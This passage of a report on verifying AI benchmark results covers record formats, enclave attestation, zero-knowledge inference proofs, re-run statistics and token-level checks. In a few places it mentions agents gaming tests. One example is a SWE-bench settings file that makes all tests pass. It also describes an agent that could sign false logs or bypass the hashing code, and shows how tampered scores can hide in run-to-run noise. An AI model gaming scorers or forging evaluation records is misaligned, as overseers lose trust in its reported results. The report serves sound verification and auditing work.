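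The headline result also depends on whether referrals count as detections. If they do, the pipeline wrongly flags 11.70% of harmless texts. If only blocks count, it wrongly flags 1.51% but catches just 0.80% of the malicious texts. Either way, it refers 68.5% of all texts to a person. Turning on the language-model reviewer increased the number of blocked texts from 51 to 1,543 without changing the figures that count referrals as detections.

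This is one system, and its creators had access an outsider would lack. They established some causes from the records and code extracts without tracing every step through the full program. Still, the outputs of the two rule engines clearly show a mismatch, which a reader of the original description probably couldn't have guessed. Two earlier versions of the paper contained errors that the audit or an earlier correction fixed, and a signature on the evaluation files would have been valid throughout.

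The audit therefore means that a record should also include the input and output of every stage, the thresholds in force for each decision and the score the system compared with them. It should preserve the order of the tasks too, since a system that adapts as it runs may treat the same input differently later.

### How much published evaluations disclose

Few readers could audit a typical published result this way, because the necessary details aren't available. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still weren't sure which to cite. The two scores came from different scaffolds, one of which had changed in the meantime.

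They then scored the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for models that only answer questions or write short programs. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five topics: the exact benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The overall score is the average over the topics that apply. The original SWE-bench paper received 0.5 for the benchmark, 0.5 for the settings and 0 for the other three topics, so its overall score is 0.20.

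The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models or identified its container image by digest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly attribute the gap to the harness topic, which applies only to agents. Their own scores don't support this, because the agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness, and removing that topic would lower the agent papers' overall average to 0.36. Cost disclosure is a better explanation, because the agent papers all received 0 for it while the others averaged 0.5.

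The individual scores are rough because one person assigned them in a single pass, and the rules seem to have shifted along the way. AgentBench received full marks for its model settings because it stated how the model chose its words and how many attempts it had. The SWE-bench paper stated both too, but received half marks because it didn't name the software that ran its open-weight model, although AgentBench hadn't named that software either. The averages may not describe the results that companies publish today, because these papers introduce benchmarks and some are several years old.

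*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found similar gaps in newer results. It collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Developers may still have the missing settings in their private logs.

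Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions in the twelve papers but no false statements. Their method checks whether a paper and its repository contain a detail, not whether the detail matches the run, so it could hardly have found an error like CASCADE's. They recommend having the harness write the record automatically, and supply patches of about 30 lines that do so for two existing agent programs. That would prevent many omissions and bring the published details closer to what ran.

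### Formats for sharing records

A common format makes it easier to compare records from different testers, but the main formats serve different purposes.

| Format | What one record describes | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | One run, with its settings, transcripts and scores | Examining and re-scoring a run |
| Every Eval Ever | Results from various harnesses, as totals or task by task | Collecting results in one structure |
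| Evaluation Cards | A reported score with details of the model and benchmark | Showing readers gaps and disagreements |
| in-toto | A step in producing software, with digests of what went in and came out | Checking that the right people carried out the right steps |
| SLSA | How a build system produced a file | Grading how difficult that evidence is to forge |

An Inspect log comes closest to the sample record above, because the harness writes it during the run. Every Eval Ever is a shared structure and a public collection, with converters for Inspect and other harnesses. Reuel and colleagues use it as the source of run data for Evaluation Cards. Each conversion can therefore lose details, and no later format can recover what Inspect didn't save.

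Evaluation Cards replace a bare benchmark name with a path of up to five levels. For example, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is traced to a particular publisher, a version called MATH-500, a category of advanced problems and accuracy as the measure. The cards also flag missing settings and conflicting scores. Their provenance signal mainly shows whether the model's developer or someone else reported the result, so it is not evidence that the stated run produced the score.

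Software engineers developed in-toto and SLSA to provide evidence of how a program was built. With in-toto, a project's owner can sign a plan that lists the permitted steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the files used and produced. Applied to an evaluation, the steps might be preparing the container, running the tasks, scoring the outputs and calculating the total. If the digest of the scores used for the total differed from the digest recorded at the scoring step, a checker would know that the scores had changed in between.

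SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, sets levels of protection for the system that builds a program. The lowest level requires only a record of the build. The next requires the build service to sign that record, and the one above it also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. This last requirement is useful for agent evaluations because an agent that can reach the key could sign a false log. SLSA would not by itself reveal a faulty test or a provider that substituted another model, since it covers how files are produced.

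A tester could use the formats together by keeping the Inspect log as the detailed record, signing its digest in an in-toto statement and sending a summary to Every Eval Ever. The summary should include the log's digest so that a reader who later obtains the log can confirm that it is the one the summary describes.

### Publishing less than the full log

Full logs have repeatedly exposed problems that summaries would have hidden. CAISI learned by reading other evaluators' transcripts that their internet settings differed from its own, and outsiders confirmed the SWE-bench history loophole in public logs. But publishing full logs can also do damage. Transcripts contain the test questions, which later models could learn in training. They may also include personal information, a company's private prompts or, in hacking tests, working attacks.

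Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations publish less of their records but make what they publish checkable. An organisation can release a signed reference to an entry in its private log, together with harmless details such as version names and digests. It can record hashes and edited summaries of sensitive messages and keep the originals under stricter access. An auditor who later sees the log can confirm that it matches the reference. Until then, other readers know only that the organisation has committed to some particular content.

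Digests can also let testers compare texts without revealing them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a digest of the system prompt in place of the prompt itself. If two testers publish the same digest, they used the same prompt. Different digests are less informative, because the prompts might differ by a single comma or entirely.

With a Merkle tree, the tester can publish the root for all 500 tasks and reveal a sample of perhaps 50 complete entries. The tester must not choose the entries, and they should be selected after the root is published. If 20 of the 500 scores are false, and a reader would recognise a false score from its transcript, a random sample of 50 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. If only one score is false, the chance falls to 10%. The method is therefore much better at exposing a heavily inflated result than a small adjustment near a threshold. It would not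 detect forged transcripts that match their scores.

As with a committed plan, each entry needs a long random string added before it is hashed. Otherwise, an outsider could discover a hidden score by trying both 0 and 1. If privacy rules later require the tester to delete a transcript, its digest can stay in the log, but nobody can check that entry again.

The CASCADE audit gives some idea of which details to keep public when the text has to stay private. The total scores would have revealed almost nothing. Each stage's output for every text would have been enough to expose the two rule engines, and the order of the decisions, with identical texts marked, would have exposed the warm-up period. But somebody had to read the harmless questions about passwords to explain why the pipeline blocked them.

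## Proving that a run took place as stated

Hashes and signatures can't show whether a dishonest tester's harness invented its results from the start. To rule this out, the tester can run the harness on hardware that certifies which program it is running, or attach a mathematical proof that the stated model produces the stated outputs.

### How hardware vouches for a program

The administrator of an ordinary server can read or change any program's memory, or replace its output. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer designed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never has, and detects tampering with it. Cloud companies sell this technology as confidential computing. Early enclaves had room only for small programs, but current ones such as Intel TDX can hold an entire virtual machine, which is enough for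 a language model.

A reader on the other side of the world can't see whether an enclave exists, so the hardware has to provide evidence. This is remote attestation. As Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, and Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describe it, the procedure goes roughly like this:

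1. The reader sends the enclave a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The hardware computes a digest of the software it loaded when the enclave started. This digest is the measurement, m.
3. The program runs on an input x, produces an output r, and gives the hardware a digest of both, d = H(x ‖ r).
4. The hardware signs all three values with a private key k that the server's administrator can't reach:

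> σ = Signₖ( m, d, nonce )

5. The reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, compares m with the measurement of the expected program, recomputes d, and confirms that the nonce is the one from step 1. An old statement fails this last check.

The hardware signs whatever digest the program gives it and does not check whether r is a benchmark score. The reader can rely on r only because the measurement m identifies a particular program, and somebody has checked in that program's source code that it hashes the real output. Every build of the source code must also give the same measurement, or the reader has nothing to compare m with.

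Jin and colleagues built a system that proves a chatbot's answer went through a particular safety filter, then tried to cheat it. They changed a line of the filter's code, altered a random byte of the signed statement, and edited the chatbot's answer after signing. The checks caught all 210 attempts. An employee who changes one task from fail to pass after the run is tampering in the same way as someone who edits the answer after signing. Unlike in the earlier examples, the employee can't sign the altered version, because the key is in the hardware.

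### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of proof to benchmarks. It assumes that the developer won't share its weights, the auditor won't show the developer the test questions, and neither controls the cloud server where the test runs.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the dataset.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes an attestation that includes the public key, so the developer and the auditor know that only the approved program can decrypt what they send.
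3. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the audit code and dataset.
4. The enclave runs the audit code on the model inside a sandbox, a restricted area from which neither should be able to interfere with the program that does the hashing.
5. The audit code returns a single combined result, R.
6. The enclave computes one digest of the weights and another of the audit code and dataset. The hardware signs a statement tying these digests to R. The enclave publishes the result and the statement in a transparency log, then shuts down.

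To use the audited model later, a user connects to a second enclave that has downloaded the audit's statement from the log. The developer loads the model into this enclave, which hashes the weights and shuts down if the digest differs from the audited one. The user checks the enclave's own attestation, sends an encrypted prompt, and receives an answer with a signed statement that links the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and R. If the answer is harmful, the user can show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

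According to the text describing the protocol, the signed statement covers the score, R, but in the published pseudocode the enclave passes only the two digests to the hardware and publishes R separately. This may be a slip in the listing, but anyone who implemented the pseudocode literally would get a signature on the model and the test but not on the score. Whoever handled publication could still change the score from 62% to 70%.

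Publishing only R also means that readers can't recalculate it from the individual scores. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a technique that would help. An enclave puts a digest of each request and its output into a Merkle tree, and one hardware signature covers the root. An evaluator could cover 500 tasks with one signature and later reveal any of them.

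In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the developer's model and attests that the compressed version came from the full one. The developer may then have the compressed version audited and serve the full one, but the attestation doesn't show that the two would get the same score.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which ran only on ordinary processors. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, with 4-bit weights, 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (harmful requests).

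| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Per token, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented server, part of which has to stay outside the enclave. Most of the remaining difference comes from doing without a GPU. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the plain processor with the GPU. The GPU also ran the model with 16-bit weights, so the gap would probably be wider at equal precision.

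At these rates, a test of 500 tasks with 20,000 output tokens each would take 63 days and cost $580 in one enclave, compared with 14 hours and $12 on the GPU. A tester could shorten the wait by renting many enclaves at once, at the same total cost.

An attested score can leave readers unsure how it was calculated. The model in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU when unreadable answers were counted as wrong and 57.4% when they were left out. The software also skipped any prompt too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A valid signature could accompany either percentage, and a reader couldn't tell from it which rule the audit code had applied. In this protocol, only the auditor and the regulator can read that code.

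### Enclaves on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, and noted that the technology did not yet work across several GPUs. Both points are now out of date. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with protection on and off. With well-configured software, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

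Standard software did much worse, losing 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid trace this mainly to the encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to every instruction sent. In a synthetic test, a step with around 181 separate instructions took 2.4 times as long as normal. When the software recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with a single instruction, the step took only 4% longer than normal. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that data transfer between the processor and the GPU was an important source of delay on an older generation of chips.

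Employees of a company called Confidential.ai wrote the Blackwell study, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the enclave takes. But unless their results are badly wrong, speed is no longer a good reason for a tester with the weights and the right hardware to skip the enclave. The record should still state whether protection was on, since a 30% slowdown could push an agent past its time limit.

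### Trusting the hardware maker

With attestation, the reader must trust whoever makes the hardware and controls its signing keys, rather than the tester. In the prototype, that party is AWS, which also runs the servers, so a signature does not protect against AWS itself. Duddu and He's system relies on Intel and Nvidia.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers. If the results agree, a forger would have had to compromise every maker's hardware. But each additional enclave also receives the weights and the secret questions, and could leak them if compromised.

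Researchers have published several kinds of attack on enclaves. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from something the enclave doesn't hide, such as timing or patterns in its encrypted memory. Other attacks disturb a running enclave, for instance by sending it false interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause to handle an event. Memory aliasing makes two addresses refer to the same physical memory, which can let an attacker bypass the enclave's protection.

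A leaked signing key would do more harm to a recorded result than leaked test questions, because whoever held the key could attest to runs that never happened. Measurements cover the hardware's own control software as well as the program, so readers can reject statements from versions with known flaws. Older results can still be in doubt, because if a flaw becomes public in June, a reader of a result from March may be unable to tell whether anyone had already exploited it.

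Low overhead also does not show how well the protection works. Asad and Grunseid say they did not audit any security property, and Duddu and He exclude side-channel attacks from their threat model.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For an evaluation, the statement might be that a model whose weights have a certain digest gives output y for input x, while the weights stay secret.

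It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation without repeating it, but a simple case shows how. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose a tester claims that matrix C is the product of A and B. The reader can pick a list of random numbers v and check whether:

> A(Bv) = Cv

If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion to compute C by the usual method. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime number p (keeping only the remainder after division by p), a false C passes with a probability of at most 1/p, which is about one in two billion for a prime near two billion. Full proof systems use more elaborate random checks that cover every step of the model. In these systems, the tester must also commit to all the values before the random numbers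 are known, and the reader sees the commitments instead of the matrices.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, were the first to demonstrate this for evaluations of many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no conversation between the two sides. Their method has four stages:

1. The developer converts the model into a list of equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. A setup procedure then produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
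2. The developer runs the benchmark normally and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. The developer creates a proof for each output, which includes a digest of the weights.
4. The developer publishes the proofs together, and anyone can check them and calculate the score. A further proof can hide the individual outputs and reveal only the total.

Customers can later challenge the developer to prove that an answer they received came from a model with the same digest. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof shows only that the developer has a model that can produce the answer, not that it used that model at the time. A benchmark proof doesn't show when the run took place either, because the developer can make the proof long afterward.

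The setup also generates secret values that would let someone forge proofs. South and colleagues rely on a public procedure with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one contributor destroyed their part of the secret.

In 2024, such proofs required too much computing power and memory to be practical for any useful language model. South and colleagues' largest language-model example was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Each proof covered one token, took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte key. At that rate, proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions one after another, with one token per answer, would have taken about 16 days.

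### How large a model can a proof cover?

Systems designed for language models have since become much faster. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved the output of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds, according to Solberg's *Sable* (2026). An earlier system, zkLLM, had already handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. Solberg's system, Sable, proves models of around 32 billion parameters, and he also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that covers a model with 400.7 billion.

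| System | Model | Reported speed of proving |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one token |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The tests used different hardware and proved different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. For example, FlashProve's default setting checks only one token for each stretch of text and doesn't check sampling. Its model also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

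Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving 500 answers of that length would take 13 hours on one GPU and cost about $32, which many testers could afford. A single processor core can check each proof in about 19 seconds without the weights.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models. FlashProve does hide the weights.

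Sable also proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic can give slightly different results depending on the software and the order of operations. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the ordinary version's at 86.3% of positions, so long answers would usually differ somewhere. The effect on benchmark scores may still be small, since the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the ordinary ones on two benchmarks. But if customers receive the ordinary version, a proven score of 70.0% belongs to a slightly different model from the one they use.

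Using whole numbers also means that the same weights, prompt and random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) always give the same text. In Sable, the seed depends on a number the client supplies. If an outside registry supplied that number instead, repeating an identical run would always give the same score, so the tester would gain nothing by running it five times and publishing the best result.

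Other researchers are trying to reduce the time and computation further. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately so that many computers can work in parallel. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that needs much less computation and reveals the values along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof includes some of the model's weights, and a path gives less assurance than a proof of every step.

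### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose an auditor writes a program that prints "70.0%" without calling the model. The enclave hashes the program, the dataset and the genuine weights, the hardware signs the result, and the attestation passes every check by a reader. The attestation is accurate, because the named code did run on the named inputs and produce 70.0%. Only someone who read the code would discover the problem.

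A less contrived case is the SWE-bench exploit in which an agent adds a settings file that makes every test appear to pass. If this run took place in an enclave, the model, tasks and scorer would all have the expected digests, and the hardware would sign a score of 100%. A zero-knowledge proof of the same scoring procedure would also be valid. The table shows what each method can establish about the terms of the formula.

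| Term | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | Digest of the loaded weights | Digest of the weights, or another commitment to them | That the public gets the same model |
| Configuration C | Every setting the program hashes | The prompt and, in some systems, the sampling | Settings left out of the digest |
| Environment E | Software inside the enclave | Usually nothing | Behaviour of outside services |
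| Scenario set S | Digest of the tasks | The inputs, or a digest of them | That the tasks are sound |
| Scorer g | Code of the scorer | Simple comparisons with a stored answer | That an agent can't fool it |
| Aggregation A and figure R | Calculation of the total | Calculation of the total | Whether there were other runs |

Zero-knowledge proofs suit multiple-choice tests much better than tests of agents, for the reason given in the entry for E. A proof for a coding task would have to cover the tests as well as the model, and South and colleagues say that proving the execution of generated code is much harder. An enclave can run ordinary software, including containers and test suites, without converting it into equations.

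Neither method stops a developer from training a model to do well on one benchmark. South and colleagues say that such a model "would verify and pass all checks". Jin and colleagues give a similar warning about their safety filter, which recognised only 54% of unsafe messages in their tests. Their system can prove that the filter ran on a message even when the filter failed to recognise that the message was unsafe.

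Whoever controls the server can also hide a run. The enclave protects its memory but depends on the server to pass its messages to the outside world. If a run is going badly, the operator can switch the machine off before any statement reaches the log, then start again. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that merely interrupt the service, which is reasonable for most purposes. When results are recorded, though, an interruption can hide a bad run, so runs still need to be registered before they start, even with an enclave.

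Jin and colleagues warn that an agent which can execute arbitrary commands inside the enclave might bypass the program the reader is relying on. Coding agents have to execute commands to do their work, so their containers need to be well separated from the software that hashes and signs the results. This separation matters even more if the enclave keeps a signing key in memory, as Duddu and He's does to save time. The enclave's encryption also blocks ordinary monitoring software, so the tester has to run the monitor inside the enclave or have the harness send transcripts out during the run.

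### Models and tools outside the enclave

Most evaluations of leading models still use an API, and an enclave on the tester's side can't show what happens on the provider's side. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the agent ran in an enclave, but GPT-5.1, which generated its answers, ran on an outside service. The attestation covered the code that sent the requests. That code can also check the service's security certificate, which is good evidence that the requests reached the genuine provider but doesn't show which model answered them.

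For such a test, the attestation protects most of C and E (the tasks, the scorer and the total), but M still depends on the provider's word. To protect M, the provider would need to run the model in its own enclave and attest the digest of the weights. Bicakci points to work by Microsoft and Anthropic on running models this way, mainly to protect private data. Even then, a developer could put a special version of the model in the enclave for the test, much as Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4 to LMArena's leaderboard. The last part of the Attestable Audits protocol helps against this by letting ordinary customers check that their model has the audited digest.

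The same problem affects web searches, package registries and judging models reached through an API. The harness can hash everything these services return, which fixes the record of what the agent or scorer received. The hashes can't establish that a search engine returned genuine results or that a judging model was the stated version. A multiple-choice test on downloaded weights can run entirely inside one enclave, but when an agent browses the web and calls a remote model, the signed statement mainly covers the harness and its record of what those services returned.

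## Re-running an evaluation and judging the difference

Few published results come with a hardware signature or a mathematical proof, so people usually check a score by repeating part of the evaluation. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes re-scoring, which applies a scoring step to stored outputs, from re-generation, which asks the model for new ones. There is also an easier check than these two, and a more demanding one.

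| Check | What the checker does | False records it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the total | Adds up the stored scores | Typing mistakes, wrong denominators, altered totals | False individual scores |
| Re-scoring | Runs the scorer on the stored outputs | Scores changed after the run, wrong scorer version | Forged outputs, another model's outputs, submissions that fool the scorer |
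| Regenerating | Runs the model again with the same code and settings | Invented results, large gains from picking the best run | Faults that the code or provider repeats every time |
| Rebuilding | Writes new code from the published description and runs it | Wrong or incomplete descriptions, bugs in the original code | Errors in the tasks or answers |

Recomputing a total takes seconds. Re-scoring 500 coding tasks requires starting 500 containers but not calling the model. Regenerating the model's outputs costs about as much as the original run, and rebuilding the evaluation adds a programmer's time.

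Adding up the scores does not reveal that the employee changed task 217 from fail to pass, because the employee also adjusted the total to match. Re-scoring the stored output gives a fail, which identifies the altered task. If the employee also replaced the output with a correct solution, re-scoring gives a pass. Having M generate a new output might then give a fail, but M can fail a task today that it solved last month, so one changed result is weak evidence of tampering.

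The first two checks should give an exact match when the scorer is an ordinary program, and any mismatch needs an explanation. Regenerated results need a statistical comparison, because some of them will change even if the record is accurate.

### Why identical settings give different outputs

The most obvious cause is random sampling at temperatures above zero. Recording the seed removes this cause, if the provider lets customers set one.

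Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the output can vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs.

The variation starts with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, (0.1 + 1000) − 1000 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1000 − 1000) gives 0.1. A language model adds millions of numbers for every token. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking. The rest of the output then builds on a different token, and an agent might open a different file.

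The order of addition depends on other customers' requests because a server processes several requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. Thinking Machines, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the variation to the changing load on the server, which affects CPUs as well as GPUs. It rejects the popular theory that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, because a typical calculation contains no step that depends on which processor finishes first.

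Providers also change their service between runs, sometimes by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and prevented its models from choosing the most likely token. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A re-run that overlapped those weeks could have produced a different score even if both testers recorded the same model name and settings.

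Thinking Machines published replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and LMSYS has built them into SGLang, a program for running language models. These routines should make exact repetition possible when the hardware and software stay the same. Zhu and Zhang (*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, 2026) tested routines of this kind on their own server by sending a model 100 requests, each to rank ten solutions. When the server was otherwise idle, repeated rankings matched exactly 98.7% of the time, excluding malformed replies. With eight other streams of requests running, they matched 89.3% of the time. The test covered only one model on one server, but it suggests that testers should measure repeatability under realistic load before relying on it.

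### Comparing two runs task by task

According to the original record, M solved 350 of the 500 tasks. Someone regenerates the outputs with the same settings, and M solves 340. It fails 25 tasks it had solved before and solves 15 it had failed.

The other 460 tasks had the same result both times, so they don't show which run did better. If only chance separates the two runs, each of the 40 changed tasks is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The difference between losses and gains would then average zero, with a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic, due to the psychologist Quinn McNemar, is:

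> z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (25 − 15) / √40 ≈ 1.58

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The usual 5% level requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96, so by that standard this re-run is not evidence of a false record.

With 40 changed tasks, the result would cross the threshold at 27 losses and 13 gains, for a total of 336 and a z of 2.21. But z depends on the number of changed tasks as well as the total. If M had lost 15 tasks and gained five, it would also have solved 340, but z would be 10/√20, or 2.24. A net loss of ten tasks is more surprising when only 20 changed, because M's results evidently vary less between runs.

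Someone who has only the two totals can't run this test. They would have to treat the runs as two unrelated samples of 500 tasks, and would need a gap of about 30 tasks for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Publishing the score of each task therefore makes a re-run much more informative without extra computation.

The test assumes that task results change independently of each other, which is false if one server outage ruins ten tasks. An auditor who re-runs many results should also expect some false alarms and may want a stricter threshold.

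A result below the threshold doesn't confirm the record either. The 95% confidence interval for the original run's advantage is about −2 to 22 tasks, so the re-run is compatible both with no inflation and with a score inflated by four percentage points. To claim that two runs agree, the checker should state beforehand how large a difference would matter, perhaps five tasks, and require the whole interval to lie within that distance of zero. The interval here is far too wide, and narrowing it requires repeated runs or more tasks.

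### How tampering can hide in the noise

An altered record could produce the same 25 losses and 15 gains. Suppose M really solved 340 tasks the first time and an employee changed ten fails to passes, choosing tasks that M can never solve. In the re-run, M fails those ten again, and ordinary variation makes it lose 15 tasks it had solved and gain 15 new ones. The checker sees the same 25 losses, 15 gains and z of 1.58 as in the honest case.

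If ordinary variation always changes the results of 30 tasks, a single re-run has about a 29% chance of detecting these ten false passes at the 5% significance level. Further re-runs help because the falsely passed tasks would keep failing. A task that M solves half the time has less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row, so ordinary variation would be hard to accept as the reason that ten tasks passed in the record and never again.

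A more careful employee would choose tasks that M sometimes solves. Suppose there are 60 such tasks, M solves each half the time, and it solved 30 in this run. Changing five of the failures to passes raises the score by one percentage point. M would solve at least 35 of the 60 in about 12% of honest runs, so no number of re-runs could distinguish this record from that of an honest run that was lucky.

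Re-scoring the stored outputs would expose the five changes immediately, unless the employee had also replaced those outputs. The employee could easily get new ones by privately rerunning M on each task until it succeeds. The transcripts would be genuine and would pass when re-scored, and the record would be false only about the number of attempts. A difference of one percentage point is usually unimportant, but it could matter a great deal if M needs 70% to win a contract.

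### Checking recorded tokens against known weights

Anyone who has the model's weights can check the stored text directly, without comparing two different outputs. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for this called Token-DiFR, which relies on how most current software samples tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest sum. The seed determines all the random numbers, so a checker who knows it can reproduce them.

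The checker feeds the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and sees which token the copy would have chosen at each point. Because the whole text is already there, the copy can process many tokens at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times faster than generating it. For each token, they calculate:

> δ = ( ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂] ) − ( ℓ[t] + T·g[t] )

Here t is the recorded token, t̂ is the copy's choice, ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the token's random number, and T is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. If the copy's choice has a sum of 5.50 and the recorded token has 5.48, δ is 0.02, a near tie that rounding could have reversed. A δ of 3 is much harder to attribute to rounding. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs, which can include runs on different kinds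 of hardware.

Honest runs matched the trusted copy on over 98% of tokens. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit weights from the original 16-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of only the model's working memory. For one of the three models, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the honest runs came from two types of GPU.

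This check applies to the text that earned the score, whereas the identity tests compare the general style of a provider's answers. In the earlier example, the company serving M sent 100 of the 500 tasks to a stronger model, whose answers would repeatedly differ from what M would have written with the recorded seed. The check would not catch a tester who tried several seeds and kept the best run, because M would have generated every token in that run.

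Like the identity tests, the check needs the model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer or someone it trusts could run it. Above temperature zero, it also needs a seed and the provider's exact sampling procedure. Testing only at temperature zero removes the need for a seed, but a dishonest provider could then serve the proper model only for requests at that setting. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model in which a smaller model drafts the text.

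In a related approach, the provider saves evidence while the model is running. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer after every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes these values and allows for rounding. Up to 38 of the 128 may differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its approximate size, and finer differences have separate limits. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches, while runs in which the provider secretly added instructions to the prompt had at least 67.

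TOPLOC made no errors in these experiments, although Ong and colleagues expect small prompt changes and light retraining to be harder to detect. They also found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculation. A fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, which is a more serious weakness for evaluations. A dishonest tester could write the correct answers by hand, feed them through M and save genuine fingerprints. Token-DiFR would probably expose this, because M would have generated different tokens.

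*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with the help of untrusted computers and used TOPLOC to audit their work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. The auditors could check a random sample because the suppliers did not know which batches it would include. An evaluator could audit a random sample of the 500 transcripts in the same way.

When applied to an agent, these methods check only what the model wrote. The checker takes the contents of files and web pages from the record, so it would not detect a false tool output.

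### Clean execution records and unstable measurements

Zhu and Zhang originally wanted to know whether a language model could tell from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They had not planned to study repeatability. Before starting, they preregistered the tests the model had to pass and the thresholds for passing. The model failed, and they published an audit of the failure.

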